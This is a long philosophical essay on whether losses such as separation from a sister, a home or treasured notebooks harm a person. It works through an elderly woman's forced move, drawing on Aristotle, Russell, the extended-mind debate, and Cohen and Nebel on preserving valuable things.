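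Kagan's division between a person and her life accounts for people feeling pulled both ways about such cases, but it's less clear that he draws it in the right place. Eden Lin describes two people with identical experiences. Adam lives an ordinary good life in the real world, while Bill spends his whole life in an experience machine, and nobody cares for him or even knows that he exists. Fanciullo, who discusses the case in a defence of hedonism, expects most people to agree with Lin that Adam is better off. Lin adds that there is something especially pitiful about Bill. That is awkward for Kagan, because the pity is for Bill himself, and it would be strange to feel sorry for his life but not for him.

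Fanciullo thinks that a hedonist can explain the pity away. If a friend has let you down for years, you may feel uneasy about relying on her even when you know for certain that she will turn up this time. In the same way, people have learned that deception usually ends in pain, and this still affects their judgement when they are told to assume that a particular deception never will. Matthew Silverstein's earlier version of this reply traced people's judgements about what is good to desires that past pleasures had reinforced. Lin objected that this would cast doubt on every such judgement, including the judgement that pleasure is good. Fanciullo answers that enjoying an experience just is taking oneself to be getting something one is genuinely attracted to. If enjoyment is the only basic good, then it is no accident that our desires tend to direct us towards what is good for us.

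Even if this explanation works, it shows only that people would pity Bill if hedonism were true. They might pity him for the same reasons if it were false, and Fanciullo accepts that the way desires are reinforced doesn't by itself support hedonism. The explanation also seems strained for the businessman, because people still think he was unlucky even though he is dead and has no future pain to worry about.

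In a later note on his post, Chappell objects to the premise itself, saying that Kagan's argument equivocates on what it means to affect someone. It seems obvious that a harm must affect the person harmed, but "affect" could mean changing something inside her or making a difference to how things stand with her, and the claim is obvious only in the second, broader sense. A woman whose husband has drowned is affected in that sense before she hears about it, and to insist that this can't matter to her wellbeing is to assume what Kagan set out to prove. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, points out that Kagan was later attracted, in 2009, to the idea that wellbeing could include enjoying states of other people, such as their knowledge, which is in some tension with limiting wellbeing to a person's intrinsic properties.

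Kagan could keep the narrow definition and accept that wellbeing matters less than people think. He says that if wellbeing is limited in extent, it may also be limited in significance, and that external goods could often be far more important to pursue. Chappell wonders what this would gain, since he would go on promoting exactly the same things and merely stop calling them welfare. That is true for a philosopher who keeps track of both wellbeing and external goods. But a housing service instructed to maximise its clients' wellbeing might track only wellbeing, and on the narrow definition it could replace Anna's sister and report no loss of wellbeing.

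### Aristotle and the fall of Priam

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses "happiness" to mean a good human life as a whole, and he identifies it with activity of the soul in accord with virtue. He therefore rejects the idea that wellbeing is an inner state. A man could have every virtue and spend his life asleep or being tortured, and nobody would say that he was living well. Living well requires acting on one's good character, and most of the things worth doing involve other people and some equipment. You can't be generous, for example, if you have nothing to give. Anna keeps her skill as an alto when she moves to the new city, but she can't sing in her choir without the other singers.

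Aristotle holds that happiness requires external goods, such as friends, wealth and political power, as well as virtuous activity. Some of these goods are tools for acting well. The lack of others, such as good children, spoils a happy life more directly. His example is Priam, the legendary king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life but in old age saw his sons killed and his city fall. Aristotle thinks no one would call a man happy whose life ended that way. But he doesn't think happiness rises and falls with every change of fortune, because it depends mainly on virtuous activity. In his view, someone of good character who suffers Priam's misfortunes will bear them with dignity and never become wretched, but he won't be blessed either.

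This gives a plausible account of what Anna loses. Some of the things she used to do have ended, such as looking after her sister and being looked after by her, even though the deceived Anna goes through the same motions. For example, when she makes soup because she thinks her sister has a cold, a stranger eats it.

Aristotle's approach also suggests the simplest reply to Kagan. A fact can be about Anna, and matter to how she is doing, without being located inside her. One such fact is that she is keeping up a friendship.

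Nonetheless, the Stoics saw a difficulty in Aristotle's position. Priam could still act bravely and kindly among the ruins. If happiness is virtuous activity, it is hard to see why he should lose it while he acts this way. If he loses it because he has lost his sons and his city, then happiness seems to consist of virtuous activity together with other things, and Aristotle has to explain what these contribute and why virtue is supposed to control happiness.

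### Russell's wider self

Russell (2012), in *Happiness for Humans*, tries to remove the difficulty by redefining what counts as part of the self. He agrees with the Stoics that happiness consists only in virtuous activity, but he denies that the people and things involved in the activity are external to it. On his view, a friendship is itself a virtuous activity, and the friend can't be separated from it. He also holds that a person's activities make up her self, so the friend is part of her self too.

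Russell calls such activities embodied. Whitton's *In Defense of a Narrow Drawing of the Boundaries of the Self* (2020) contrasts them with formalized activities, which are entirely up to the person. Anna can treat people with respect wherever the housing service sends her, but she can go on living beside her sister only if her sister is there too.

Russell's main argument starts from the experience of loss. Someone who loses a spouse or a career has to rethink what she can do in the world, just as someone who loses a limb does. By happiness, Russell means the final end of a person's practical reasoning, what she ought ultimately to live for, and her happiness in this sense depends on what she can actually do. If a loss changes her possibilities radically enough, then planning for her happiness afterwards is in effect planning for a different self. Russell concludes that her self must have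 included what she lost.

This is a practical claim about where Anna should draw the boundary of her self when she considers how to live. Russell uses "self" to mean a person's identity, which is made up of the central relationships, commitments and projects without which she could no longer recognise her life as her own. The claim doesn't mean that Anna's sister is literally a part of her body or mind, or that Anna ceases to exist when she boards the train.

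Not everything familiar to Anna is part of her self in this sense. A thing is part of it only if one of her activities couldn't continue without that thing. Whitton gives the example of a marriage, which may not depend on the neighbourhood where the couple live. The neighbourhood is then just part of their circumstances, but if their relationship works only there, it counts as well. Anna's sister easily passes this test. The choir passes if what Anna does each week is sing with these particular people, but not if any choir would do. If she used her notebooks only to look things up, a copy would serve. But if she has been rereading and annotating those same pages for decades, losing them ends an activity, and the possession matters in a way that the lists of goods in the previous section didn't allow for.

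Russell's account also implies that the replicas are bad for Anna, because her life beside her sister has ended whether or not she notices. The account has more trouble explaining simpler harms, such as pain. Suppose that Anna's arthritis hurts all day but she sings, visits and writes as well as ever. If happiness consists only in virtuous activity, the pain doesn't make her life any worse, which is hard to believe. Widening the self may also be unnecessary. The argument from loss shows that Anna's possibilities for action depended on her sister, but this could just mean that her wellbeing depended on someone outside her.

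Jay Elliott doubts that any Aristotelian has managed to combine the claim that happiness is virtuous activity with the claim that it needs external goods. He thinks Russell's attempt is the most sophisticated so far, but that it also fails. If the claims can't be combined, he suggests, philosophers should either take Stoicism much more seriously than they have or depart more radically from Aristotle. The second option seems less drastic than it sounds, because although someone who counts friendship and the absence of pain as goods alongside virtue gives up the idea that virtue controls happiness, she can easily explain why Priam's life went badly.

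### Two objections to the wider self

Whitton agrees with Russell that happiness is virtuous activity, and that the boundary of the self should depend on what is useful for thinking about how to live. But Whitton draws that boundary much more narrowly, around what a person absolutely controls, and treats everything else, including the condition of her body, as part of her circumstances.

One of Whitton's objections is that the wider self rules out some useful reflection. Someone whose partner discourages him from becoming a better person can take his own conduct as given and ask whether the relationship is a good one to be in. He can also take the relationship as given and ask how to handle it well. He may conclude from the first question that he should never have got involved, and from the second that he can't just walk out, because he has acquired responsibilities. Together, these conclusions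 imply that he should leave responsibly. To ask the second question, he has to treat the relationship as a circumstance he faces, which Whitton thinks he can't do while counting it as part of himself. Nothing is lost by adopting the narrow self instead, because he can still consider how much his activity would change if his partner or job were gone.

Both questions are worth asking, but it isn't obvious that Russell has to give up either of them. People with a bad knee can ask how to manage it sensibly while still regarding it as their own. Whitton would reply that the knee is a circumstance too. That answer is consistent, but a self that excludes a person's own body parts is a device for deliberation, and we can't use it to settle what is good for the whole woman who has to move house. Whitton even allows that keeping a job or a relationship can matter to a person's happiness although it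 is outside her control. So the narrow view of the self doesn't by itself support the conclusion that outside losses harm people only through their inner effects.

The other objection is that people know little about one another. Whitton draws on Haruki Murakami's novel *Norwegian Wood*, in which Toru devotes himself to helping Naoko recover from the suicide of her childhood sweetheart and believes she could come to share a life with him in Tokyo. Murakami suggests that Toru is radically wrong, and that what he doesn't know about Naoko undermines what he thought he knew. Someone who makes another person part of his good is likely to build his happiness around a simplified picture of her. He then has a motive to keep her as he pictures her, even if she has outgrown him.

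Whitton considers two ways of repairing Russell's view. A husband could take his good to be living with his wife however she turns out, but then he can't recognise that some changes in her would be reasons to part. Or he could commit himself only to her having certain characteristics, but he would still be tempted to preserve those. On the narrow view, he engages with her as well as he can and remembers that there is more to her than he sees.

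The warning is sensible, and Anna should heed it if her sister wants to retire to Spain. But it is a weaker objection to Russell than Whitton thinks. Anyone who believes a relationship is good for her has a motive to cling to it, wherever she draws the boundary of her self, and Whitton accepts that relationships can be good to have. The fact that a belief may tempt people to behave badly is also only weak evidence that it is false. And the objection doesn't apply to houses and notebooks, because they have no plans for Anna to frustrate.

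Russell regards both ways of drawing the boundary as practical stances, and he thinks no deeper fact about who a person really is decides between them. Someone who follows the Stoics keeps her happiness through any disaster, but she misses the fulfilment that comes from committing herself to particular people. If she does commit herself, she can lose that fulfilment overnight. Russell chooses to risk that loss, with evident misgivings. He doesn't claim to have refuted the Stoics, and he doesn't expect either side to produce a proof.

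If the choice is personal, a housing service shouldn't make it for Anna by treating her sister as a circumstance it can rearrange. But it can't be entirely up to Anna either, or she could make any loss harmless by deciding afterwards that the thing had never been part of her life. The adapted Anna may have come close to doing that. It seems more accurate to say that forty years in the house and a lifetime with her sister determined what her activities were, and that changing her mind later can't alter what the move ended.

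## Possessions as part of the self

On Russell's view, Anna's notebooks belong to her self only if something she does couldn't continue without those very pages. Consumer researchers, philosophers of mind and lawyers have other reasons for counting belongings as part of their owner. If any of these reasons is good, there is a short argument that losing the belongings is bad for her:

1. Some of a person's possessions are parts of her self.
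2. Destroying a part of her self impairs it.
3. Impairing her self harms her.
4. So destroying some of her possessions harms her.

The harm wouldn't depend on how Anna felt, and it would be pro tanto, so the benefits of a warm flat could still outweigh it. However, the argument works only if "self" has one meaning throughout, and writers on the "extended self" use the phrase for three different claims. The psychological claim is that people include belongings in their picture of themselves. The cognitive claim is that some objects are literally parts of a person's mind. The narrative claim is that objects support the memories a person uses to form her life story, and so support her sense of who she is.

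### Belongings in a person's picture of herself

William James wrote in 1890 that a man's self, in the widest sense, is the sum of all that he can call his, including his house, his children, his yacht and his bank account. His reason was that people feel about these things much as they feel about themselves, triumphant when they prosper and downcast when they dwindle. The philosopher Richard Heersmink quotes the passage in *Varieties of the extended self* and thinks this reason is insufficient. Losing a yacht may make a man miserable, but something can affect his emotions without being part of him.

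Belk (1988), in *Possessions and the Extended Self*, brought the idea into consumer research, arguing that possessions both contribute to people's identities and reflect them. His extended self includes other people, places and even body parts as well as belongings. The article became the most cited in its journal's history, according to Ladik, Carrillat and Tadajewski (2015), in *Belk's (1988) "Possessions and the extended self" Revisited*. They also report that the marketing scholar Joel Cohen criticized the concept in 1989 for lacking meaning and explanatory power. They attribute his criticism largely to his positivism, but he had a point, because knowing that something is part of a person's extended self isn't enough to tell whether losing it will hurt them.

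In "Property and Personhood" (1982), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin distinguished personal property from fungible property. Personal property, in her sense, is bound up with its owner, whereas fungible property matters to its owner only for what she could exchange it for. If a wedding ring is stolen from a jeweller, insurance money makes up the loss, but the price of a new ring won't make up the loss to someone who has worn hers lovingly for years. Radin took pain that a replacement can't relieve as a sign that the lost thing was personal. She didn't think every such pain deserves legal protection, since people can also form unhealthy attachments to things.

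Ferraro, Escalas and Bettman (2010), in *Our possessions, our selves*, tested whether people grieve more for things they link to themselves. In the first of two online studies, 137 adults recalled permanently losing a cherished possession, such as a diamond ring, a towel or an umbrella. They rated how much they had missed it and how upset they had been, and later how far they agreed with statements such as "This possession was part of who I am". In the second study, 361 people imagined losing a favourite possession that they had bought for themselves or received as a gift. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

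In both studies, people who linked a possession more closely to themselves reported more grief. In the first, people whose link was ten points stronger scored about two points higher on missing the possession and three points higher on sadness and upset. On its own, the strength of the link accounts for about 12 to 20 per cent of the variation in grief across the two studies. It still predicted grief when Ferraro and colleagues allowed for how important the possession was to its owner and how happy it made her. The possession's price had no detectable effect on the link. The link depended much more on whether the possession stood for something the owner based her self-respect on, so someone who cares more about family than achievement may grieve for a lost photograph but not for a lost trophy.

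Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that these were correlations, and the order of the questions may have strengthened them. Participants rated their grief first, so someone who had just recalled being miserable about losing an umbrella might have concluded that it had been part of her. Another limitation is that the second study measured only how upset people expected to be.

Ferraro and colleagues also summarise older research on real losses. Burglary victims told the criminologist Mike Maguire that their psychological losses were greater than their financial ones, and that the burglary had changed the type of person they were. This fits the idea that people lose part of themselves when they lose their things. But in a burglary a stranger also goes through the victim's bedroom, and that could change a person even if the burglar took nothing.

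A more basic problem with using such findings to support the first premise is that they are evidence of how people picture themselves, and people can be wrong about themselves. A man may think of himself as a skier because of the skis in his garage, although he last used them twenty years ago. If someone steals them, his picture of himself may suffer, but he was already no longer a skier. People can also make the opposite mistake, by regarding a diary as mere stationery until they lose it and start missing appointments.

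### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, make a bolder claim about a narrower class of objects. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by ninety degrees takes about a second in one's head but about three tenths of a second on the screen, including the time to choose and press the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if an implant in a player's brain performed the same rotation, it would count as part of her thinking. The only obvious difference is that the screen is outside her skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

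Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

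Clark and Chalmers reject the view that, before looking up the address, Otto believed only that it was in his notebook. This view would add a step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does. They find that step as pointless as a step about Inga's beliefs about her own memory, which nobody includes when explaining her walk.

They don't think that just any written record is part of a mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

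- He rarely acts without consulting it when its contents would be relevant.
- Its contents are directly available to him without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, and the entry is there because he did.

They regard the first three features as crucial but are unsure about the fourth, because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

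Anna's photographs are unlikely to qualify, because she doesn't look at them before deciding what to do. Most of her notebooks probably don't qualify either. But suppose she keeps one beside the telephone that lists the doses of her tablets, when the boiler needs attention, and what she has promised to whom. If she consults it every day and trusts it automatically, it comes close to Otto's notebook, even though her memory is much better than his.

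Clark and Chalmers conclude that an extended mind implies an extended self. They argue that Inga's beliefs are part of who she is, even though she is conscious of very few of them at any moment, and they see no good reason to exclude Otto's beliefs just because his are written on paper. Many philosophers resist this step. In *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, Harris (2020) rejects several arguments for extended selves, each based on a different account of what makes someone the same person over time.

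The phrase "part of who he is" also needs care. Otto can use the museum's address in his thinking, but it is hardly part of his identity in the way a marriage might be. If the notebook is part of him, losing it is bad in the way that brain damage is bad, even if he isn't attached to any of the entries.

The best-known objection to the cognitive claim, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that its defenders confuse what causes thinking with what thinking consists of. Otto's brain and notebook may interact constantly, but this doesn't show that the notebook is part of his thinking, just as a mathematician's use of a pencil doesn't show that the pencil does arithmetic. Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people read them in a certain way. The rival view, which Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe as embedded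 cognition in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, is that Otto's thinking happens inside his head and the notebook helps it from outside.

Clark and Chalmers can answer that their argument rests on the job the notebook does for Otto, not just on his interacting with it. Whether doing the same job is enough to make the notebook part of his mind remains unsettled, but this matters less to the question of harm. If you smash a short-sighted man's glasses, he can't read, and we can agree that he is worse off without deciding whether the glasses were part of his visual system. Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, whichever side is right. So a version of the argument survives if Anna merely depends on an object to think or remember, although the harm then comes from losing that ability as a result of losing the object.

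Clark gives a real example in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). Some people with Alzheimer's disease in St Louis were living alone even though their scores on standard tests suggested that they couldn't. Carolyn Baum, an occupational therapist, and her colleagues visited them and found that they had filled their homes with memory aids, including labels on doors, photographs with names on them, and books for recording plans. They kept pots and pans in plain view so that they didn't have to remember which cupboard to look in.

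Moving one of these people to a tidy new flat could leave her unable to cook, even if she wasn't fond of the old kitchen. Clark's example doesn't measure how people like her fare after a move, but it makes the mechanism easy to understand. It also shows why an assessment in an unfamiliar clinic could badly underestimate what a person can do at home.

### Belongings and the story of a life

Photographs rarely tell people where to go or when to take a tablet, but they may matter to the self for another reason. The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that a person's identity consists in their story of their own life. The story is selective and told from the person's point of view. They needn't have worked it all out in advance, but they should be able to tell parts of it when asked, and it should be mostly true.

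Heersmink (2017), in *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects*, adds that people rely on objects to keep such stories going. These objects, which the sociologist Sherry Turkle calls evocative objects, include furniture, letters, clothes and musical instruments. Heersmink claims that they trigger memories of one's past and sometimes partly constitute those memories. He cites an interview study in which Daniela Petrelli, Steve Whittaker and Jens Brockmeier concluded that ordinary things become mementos because of the time or emotion their owners have put into them, and not usually because of how they look. Heersmink thinks this understates the role of the objects themselves, since only that specific object, with its own shape and colour, can evoke that specific memory.

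He is probably right that appearance matters. But a replica with the same shape and colour would presumably evoke the same memory, as long as the owner didn't know it was a replica. So the deceived Anna can still tell the story of her life, and the narrative claim doesn't show that she needs the originals.

Other people can prompt memories in the same way. Heersmink reports a conversation in which a couple try to remember a show they saw on their honeymoon more than forty years earlier. The wife has forgotten the title but recalls that John Hanson was in it, which prompts her husband to name *The Desert Song*. Neither could have produced the answer alone. Anna's sister has known her for seventy years and presumably often helps her remember in this way, so when the housing service separates them, Anna probably loses the ability to recall some of her past, as well as her sister's company.

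Adams and Aizawa's distinction applies to mementos too. A photograph that reminds Anna of a holiday is a cue, and the memory it prompts is in her head. But if she can no longer recall the holiday without the photograph, the memory is of little use to her once the photograph is gone. Losing the boxes could then leave her with less of a story to tell, and on Schechtman's view this diminishes her self. Peter Goldie holds the more modest view that people have a sense of themselves as having a story, without being made of one. If he is right, losing the photographs changes how Anna experiences her past but doesn't remove a part of her.

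### Exact copies and welcome losses

Suppose the housing service had scanned every page of the book beside Anna's telephone, and an exact copy was waiting for her when she arrived. The removal van has lost the original, but she can still look up her tablets. If the book was part of her mind, she has lost part of her mind without being impaired. This isn't odd, since bodies shed skin cells all day, and Clark and Chalmers allow that Otto keeps his beliefs while he is in the shower and can't reach his notebook. The second premise is therefore true only when nothing else does what the missing part did.

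The copy also seems to satisfy the fourth of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, since each entry is there because Anna once accepted it. So on the cognitive claim, the deceived Anna has lost nothing as long as the copyist was accurate. If he misread a dose, she would have acquired a false belief without noticing. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote down the wrong street long ago, so he believes the museum is on 51st Street and walks there.

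However, a copy that preserves only the information may not be an adequate replacement, depending on the person as well as the thing. Someone who has used a book for decades knows roughly where on the page to look, and a neatly typed transcript would slow her down at first. Most people would adjust within weeks, but someone with dementia might never do so. Even a complete set of copies of her belongings could therefore be inadequate if her flat were arranged differently.

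The third premise, that impairing the self harms the person, is hard to defend when people are happy to part with their things. For example, a man might sell his motorcycle when he has a child. His self-image has lost a part that was once central to it, but if he had finished with that side of his life, it would be strange to say that the sale harmed him at all. People who lose things against their will can sometimes feel similarly. Wildfire victims viewed buying replacements as a chance to redefine who they were, according to a 1996 study by Shay Sayre and David Horne that Ferraro and colleagues describe. The study looked at replaceable items, so it doesn't show that anyone was glad to lose family photographs.

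According to Heersmink, Luciano Floridi thinks that the more memories people store outside themselves, the less freedom they have to decide who to be. Having fewer mementos might therefore sometimes be welcome. For example, a woman who throws out the letters from an unhappy marriage may want that freedom.

A defender of the third premise could compare these people to someone who gladly donates a kidney to her brother but is still physically worse off in one respect. The comparison works when someone loses a function. Otto would be harmed in one respect if he gave his notebook away, however generous he felt. The comparison doesn't work for the motorcyclist, who has given up nothing that he still wants or needs.

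The argument therefore succeeds only for some belongings. If "self" means self-image, it is easy to show that possessions are part of it, but losing them may be harmless. If "self" means the mind, impairing it is bad for a person, but far fewer possessions are part of it, and a good copy of one that is lost can often prevent the impairment. The narrative claim falls between these two. More of Anna's possessions support her memories than guide her daily actions, and losing some of those memories is a real loss if she wanted to keep them, but she could live well without remembering every holiday.

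### Whether damaging a device is an assault

Carter and Palermos argue in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016) that if the cognitive claim is true, deliberately wrecking certain devices is a personal assault on their owner as well as damage to her property. They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental and other faculties, so the conclusion follows if a device is such a part. The definition draws on a UK precedent under which bodily injury can include injury to the organs, nervous system or brain. They admit that the legal and ethical theorists who describe assault in terms of faculties have probably never considered whether minds extend.

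They also have their own test, which counts a device as part of someone's mind only if the person and the device continuously act on each other in a feedback loop. Friends' numbers stored on a phone don't count, because the person just looks them up, but working through a difficult calculation on paper does. This test would classify Anna's notebooks quite differently from Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The book beside the telephone might fail, if she only reads it. The notebooks she has been annotating for decades could pass, since what she writes affects what she thinks when she next reads the page, and that leads her to write something else.

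To illustrate the proposal, Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker whose software ruins two laptops. One is brand new. The owner of the other has spent a couple of years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. On their view, only the second owner has been assaulted.

Their most persuasive case is that of Neil Harbisson, who was born seeing only in monochrome. He wears a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds, and in 2004 he persuaded the UK passport authorities to let him keep it on for his photograph. At a demonstration in 2012, police who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off his head. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the struggle had left his body unharmed but scrambled the sounds he heard for each colour. It does seem wrong to treat that damage like a scratch on a car. But Harbisson's device is attached to his skull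 and works like a sense organ, so the case doesn't show much about laptops.

Carter and Palermos find some encouragement in *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction based on a warrantless search of a man's phone. Chief Justice Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for a feature of human anatomy. As Carter and Palermos acknowledge, the ruling is about searches. It doesn't make breaking a phone an assault.

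An obvious objection to treating the destruction of a device as assault is that devices are easy to replace. Carter and Palermos reply that bionic legs may one day be as good as real ones, and that it would be disturbing if cutting off someone's leg then counted only as property damage. This is a good answer about how to classify the attack, but it doesn't show that the victim has suffered much harm. Someone whose new leg worked perfectly the next morning would have been badly wronged but not lastingly impaired. Carter and Palermos accept that backups may, for now, stop the destruction of hardware from counting as assault, but they worry about attacks on the backups.

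Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that their test counts too much as part of the mind and conflicts with the common assumption that some thinking happens entirely inside the brain. The more telling criticism is a dilemma about the ethics. Either calling the damage an assault is only a new label that follows from redrawing the boundary of the person, or it is meant to do more and relies on the mistaken idea that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage.

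The dilemma seems right about the general case. A light shove is an assault in ordinary speech, and burning the only copy of someone's life's work is much worse, whatever one calls it. Carter and Palermos themselves mention people with dementia or brain damage who use their phones and social media accounts in place of memory. Wrecking such a person's phone is so serious because of what she can no longer do, and one can see that without settling where her mind ends.

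Legal writers have nonetheless kept developing the idea. Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, compares mind-extending objects to clothing and eyeglasses, and argues that unlawfully damaging them should count as a bodily violation, similar to battery. Palermos expanded his own case in his book *Cyborg Rights* (2025), where he concludes that intentionally damaging such objects is assault. He also concedes that the entries in Otto's notebook may not be beliefs, but says Otto's mind still extends because his whole process of storing and retrieving information does.

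Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, doubts that stored data and thoughts belong in the same category. He asks whether the law should treat someone who tampers with a person's devices like someone who manipulates her mind by torture. He allows that a device can be more useful than a memory. A walker on a mountain at nightfall might rather lose his hazy memory of the path than the route saved on his phone. But Capriati thinks people value their thoughts for something other than usefulness, perhaps because nobody can translate them exactly into words, and he insists that "we are not the information that has been collected about us."

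That is a fair warning against treating a copied hard drive as a captured mind, but it doesn't address the case of the walker whose phone has died, which is the one that resembles Anna's. Anna's case doesn't depend on the concept of assault either. Her boxes went missing through carelessness, so nobody assaulted her even by Carter and Palermos's definition, but an accident can impair a person as much as an attack can.

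### Sorting Anna's belongings

The book beside the telephone is the clearest example of a belonging whose loss impairs Anna. Without it she may take the wrong dose or break a promise, whether the book was part of her memory or only something it relied on. An accurate copy would prevent most of the damage. Losing the notebooks she has been annotating would also impair her if she still thinks with them, because she can't go back to a line of thought whose earlier stages are lost. Losing the arrangement of her kitchen would impair her if her memory were failing, but at present she can learn where things go in the flat.

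Losing her photographs mainly causes her grief. A few of them may also be her only way of reaching certain memories, in which case losing them impairs her too. Losing notebooks that she finished years ago and never opens may cause only grief. This doesn't make the grief a mistake, because she may value those particular pages for their own sake, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it reasonable to do, even if they aren't part of her.

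Losing the kettle or the spare bedding would do neither. The same could be true of losing the most valuable thing in the house, such as a sideboard she never liked, since price did not predict which possessions people linked to themselves in Ferraro and colleagues' second study.

A removal firm couldn't sort these things by looking at them, because the categories depend on what Anna does with each one. Clowes and colleagues raise a similar problem about online files. Someone at a storage company who wanted to leave people's extended minds alone would first have to find out which files were part of those minds, and that might mean prying into how people used their files. The housing service can more easily ask Anna before anyone packs the boxes.

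Her mood afterwards would be a much poorer guide. Once she has adapted, Anna no longer grieves for the photographs, and she can say exactly which boxes failed to arrive. But if some of the pictures were her only way of remembering a particular summer, she still can't remember it, and she may not be able to say what she has forgotten.

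## People and things that cannot be replaced

Suppose the housing service tries to make amends by finding Anna a house as good as her old one, in a street where the neighbours are at least as kind and amusing as her sister. It can't trace the boxes, but it buys her handsome new notebooks. Most people would think something is still missing. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* contrasts losing a book with losing a beloved. Someone who receives another copy of the book is often as well off as before in every relevant respect, but someone whose beloved has died can't just get another one.

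It is harder to say what makes a thing irreplaceable. Anna's kettle has a history that no other kettle shares, so in a trivial sense it is irreplaceable too. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, proposes a stricter test, on which a thing is meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if no substitute would be valuable in the same way. An umbrella fails the test because any other umbrella also keeps the rain off. The test concerns the kind of value a thing has, not the amount, so the owner of an irreplaceable painting may still have good reason to sell it. Similarly, Anna's notebooks could be irreplaceable even if the flat is worth more to her.

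### Cohen's eraser

G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser for his whole academic career, and by the end it was dingy and no longer square. He wrote, "I want my eraser, with its history," and said he would hate to lose it even if he could have another of exactly the same shape and colour.

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, distinguishes the value a thing bears from two ways of valuing it. The value a painting bears includes its beauty, and another painting might be just as beautiful. A thing has personal value for someone who values it because of its special relation to her, as Cohen valued his eraser. She recognises its particular value when she values it as the particular valuable thing it is, whether or not she has any history with it. Cohen thinks both ways of valuing are reasonable, and he defends a bias towards keeping what has value even when something more valuable could replace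 it. He thinks that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

Cohen calls this attitude conservatism, although he was a Marxist. He accepts that a large enough improvement can justify replacing something, but he declines to say how heavily the bias should weigh against other considerations. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disagrees with his decision to leave this open.

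Particular value explains only part of Anna's loss. If someone has thrown her notebooks away, something valuable may no longer exist, and anyone could regret that. But her house is still standing and her sister is alive. The move has only separated Anna from them, so their value to her must depend on her relation to them, which is what Cohen means by personal value.

There is also a problem with treating particular value as an additional amount of value, as Bader, reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that reprints Cohen's essay, points out. Write V(x) for the value a thing bears and Δ(x) for the bonus it gets for already existing. Then one should replace x with y only if

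V(y) − V(x) > Δ(x).

Suppose an old house has a value of 10, plus a bonus of 3 for already existing. One should demolish it to build a house worth 14, but not to build one worth 12. If someone builds the house worth 12 anyway, it now exists and has its own bonus, say 3 again. In retrospect, the builder has given up 13 and gained 15, so one should lament the plan and then be glad that it went ahead. Bader suggests it is more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect. That seems right, because a bonus is only more value, and Cohen wanted to deny that things matter only because of the value in them.

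Others doubt that Cohen's examples support any such bias. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that someone who always wants to maximise value can often agree with Cohen about what to keep, because a thing's history may be part of its value. Sass then imagines an old building and a convenient new office block that is a thousandth of a unit more valuable, even after history is counted. If the old building still seems worth keeping, that looks like evidence for Cohen. But the maximiser can reply that people who feel this way still think the old building is more valuable, despite the stipulation.

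O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that Cohen's own cases don't favour his thesis, and offers a better case. It compares a history in which a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment with one in which the thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to object to the destruction itself. The example is ingenious but very unlike Anna's case. On either view, someone who judged the value of her notebooks by the quality of their paper would be mistaken.

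### Three reasons to keep a thing

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) argues that Cohen's principle covers too much. A pleasant sensation is valuable in itself, but nobody has reason to hold on to one when a slightly better one is available. Nebel instead proposes "object-affecting conservatism", the view that we have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and being preserved is good for it. Many philosophers accept that coming into existence can't be better for something than never existing. On that view, destroying one sculpture to make another is bad for the first and doesn't benefit the second, so the replacement doesn't cancel the loss.

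Nebel applies this to friendships. Breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and ending the friendship is worse for it. This would give the housing service a reason not to separate Anna from her sister even if both would make better friends elsewhere, and the reason wouldn't depend on what anyone at the service felt about them. Some readers will doubt that a friendship has a good of its own, and Nebel doesn't insist that it does. Even if it does, we would need a further argument to show that what is bad for the friendship is also bad for Anna.

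In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) argues that the loss harms the person. People become familiar with the things in their lives, and come to rely on them, through regular contact and attention. Breaking such an attachment is painful, and that harm matters morally. The thing need not be worth much, so the account covers Cohen's eraser as well as great paintings.

Attachments also fade gradually, and Quigley thinks this gives him an advantage over Nebel. Suppose a month after the move the service offers to take Anna home, which would mean ending a promising new friendship. She still seems to have a special reason to go back, though it will weaken over the years. Nebel can say that both friendships are worth preserving, but he has no clear reason to favour the one the move has already interrupted. Quigley can simply say that Anna is still attached to her old life.

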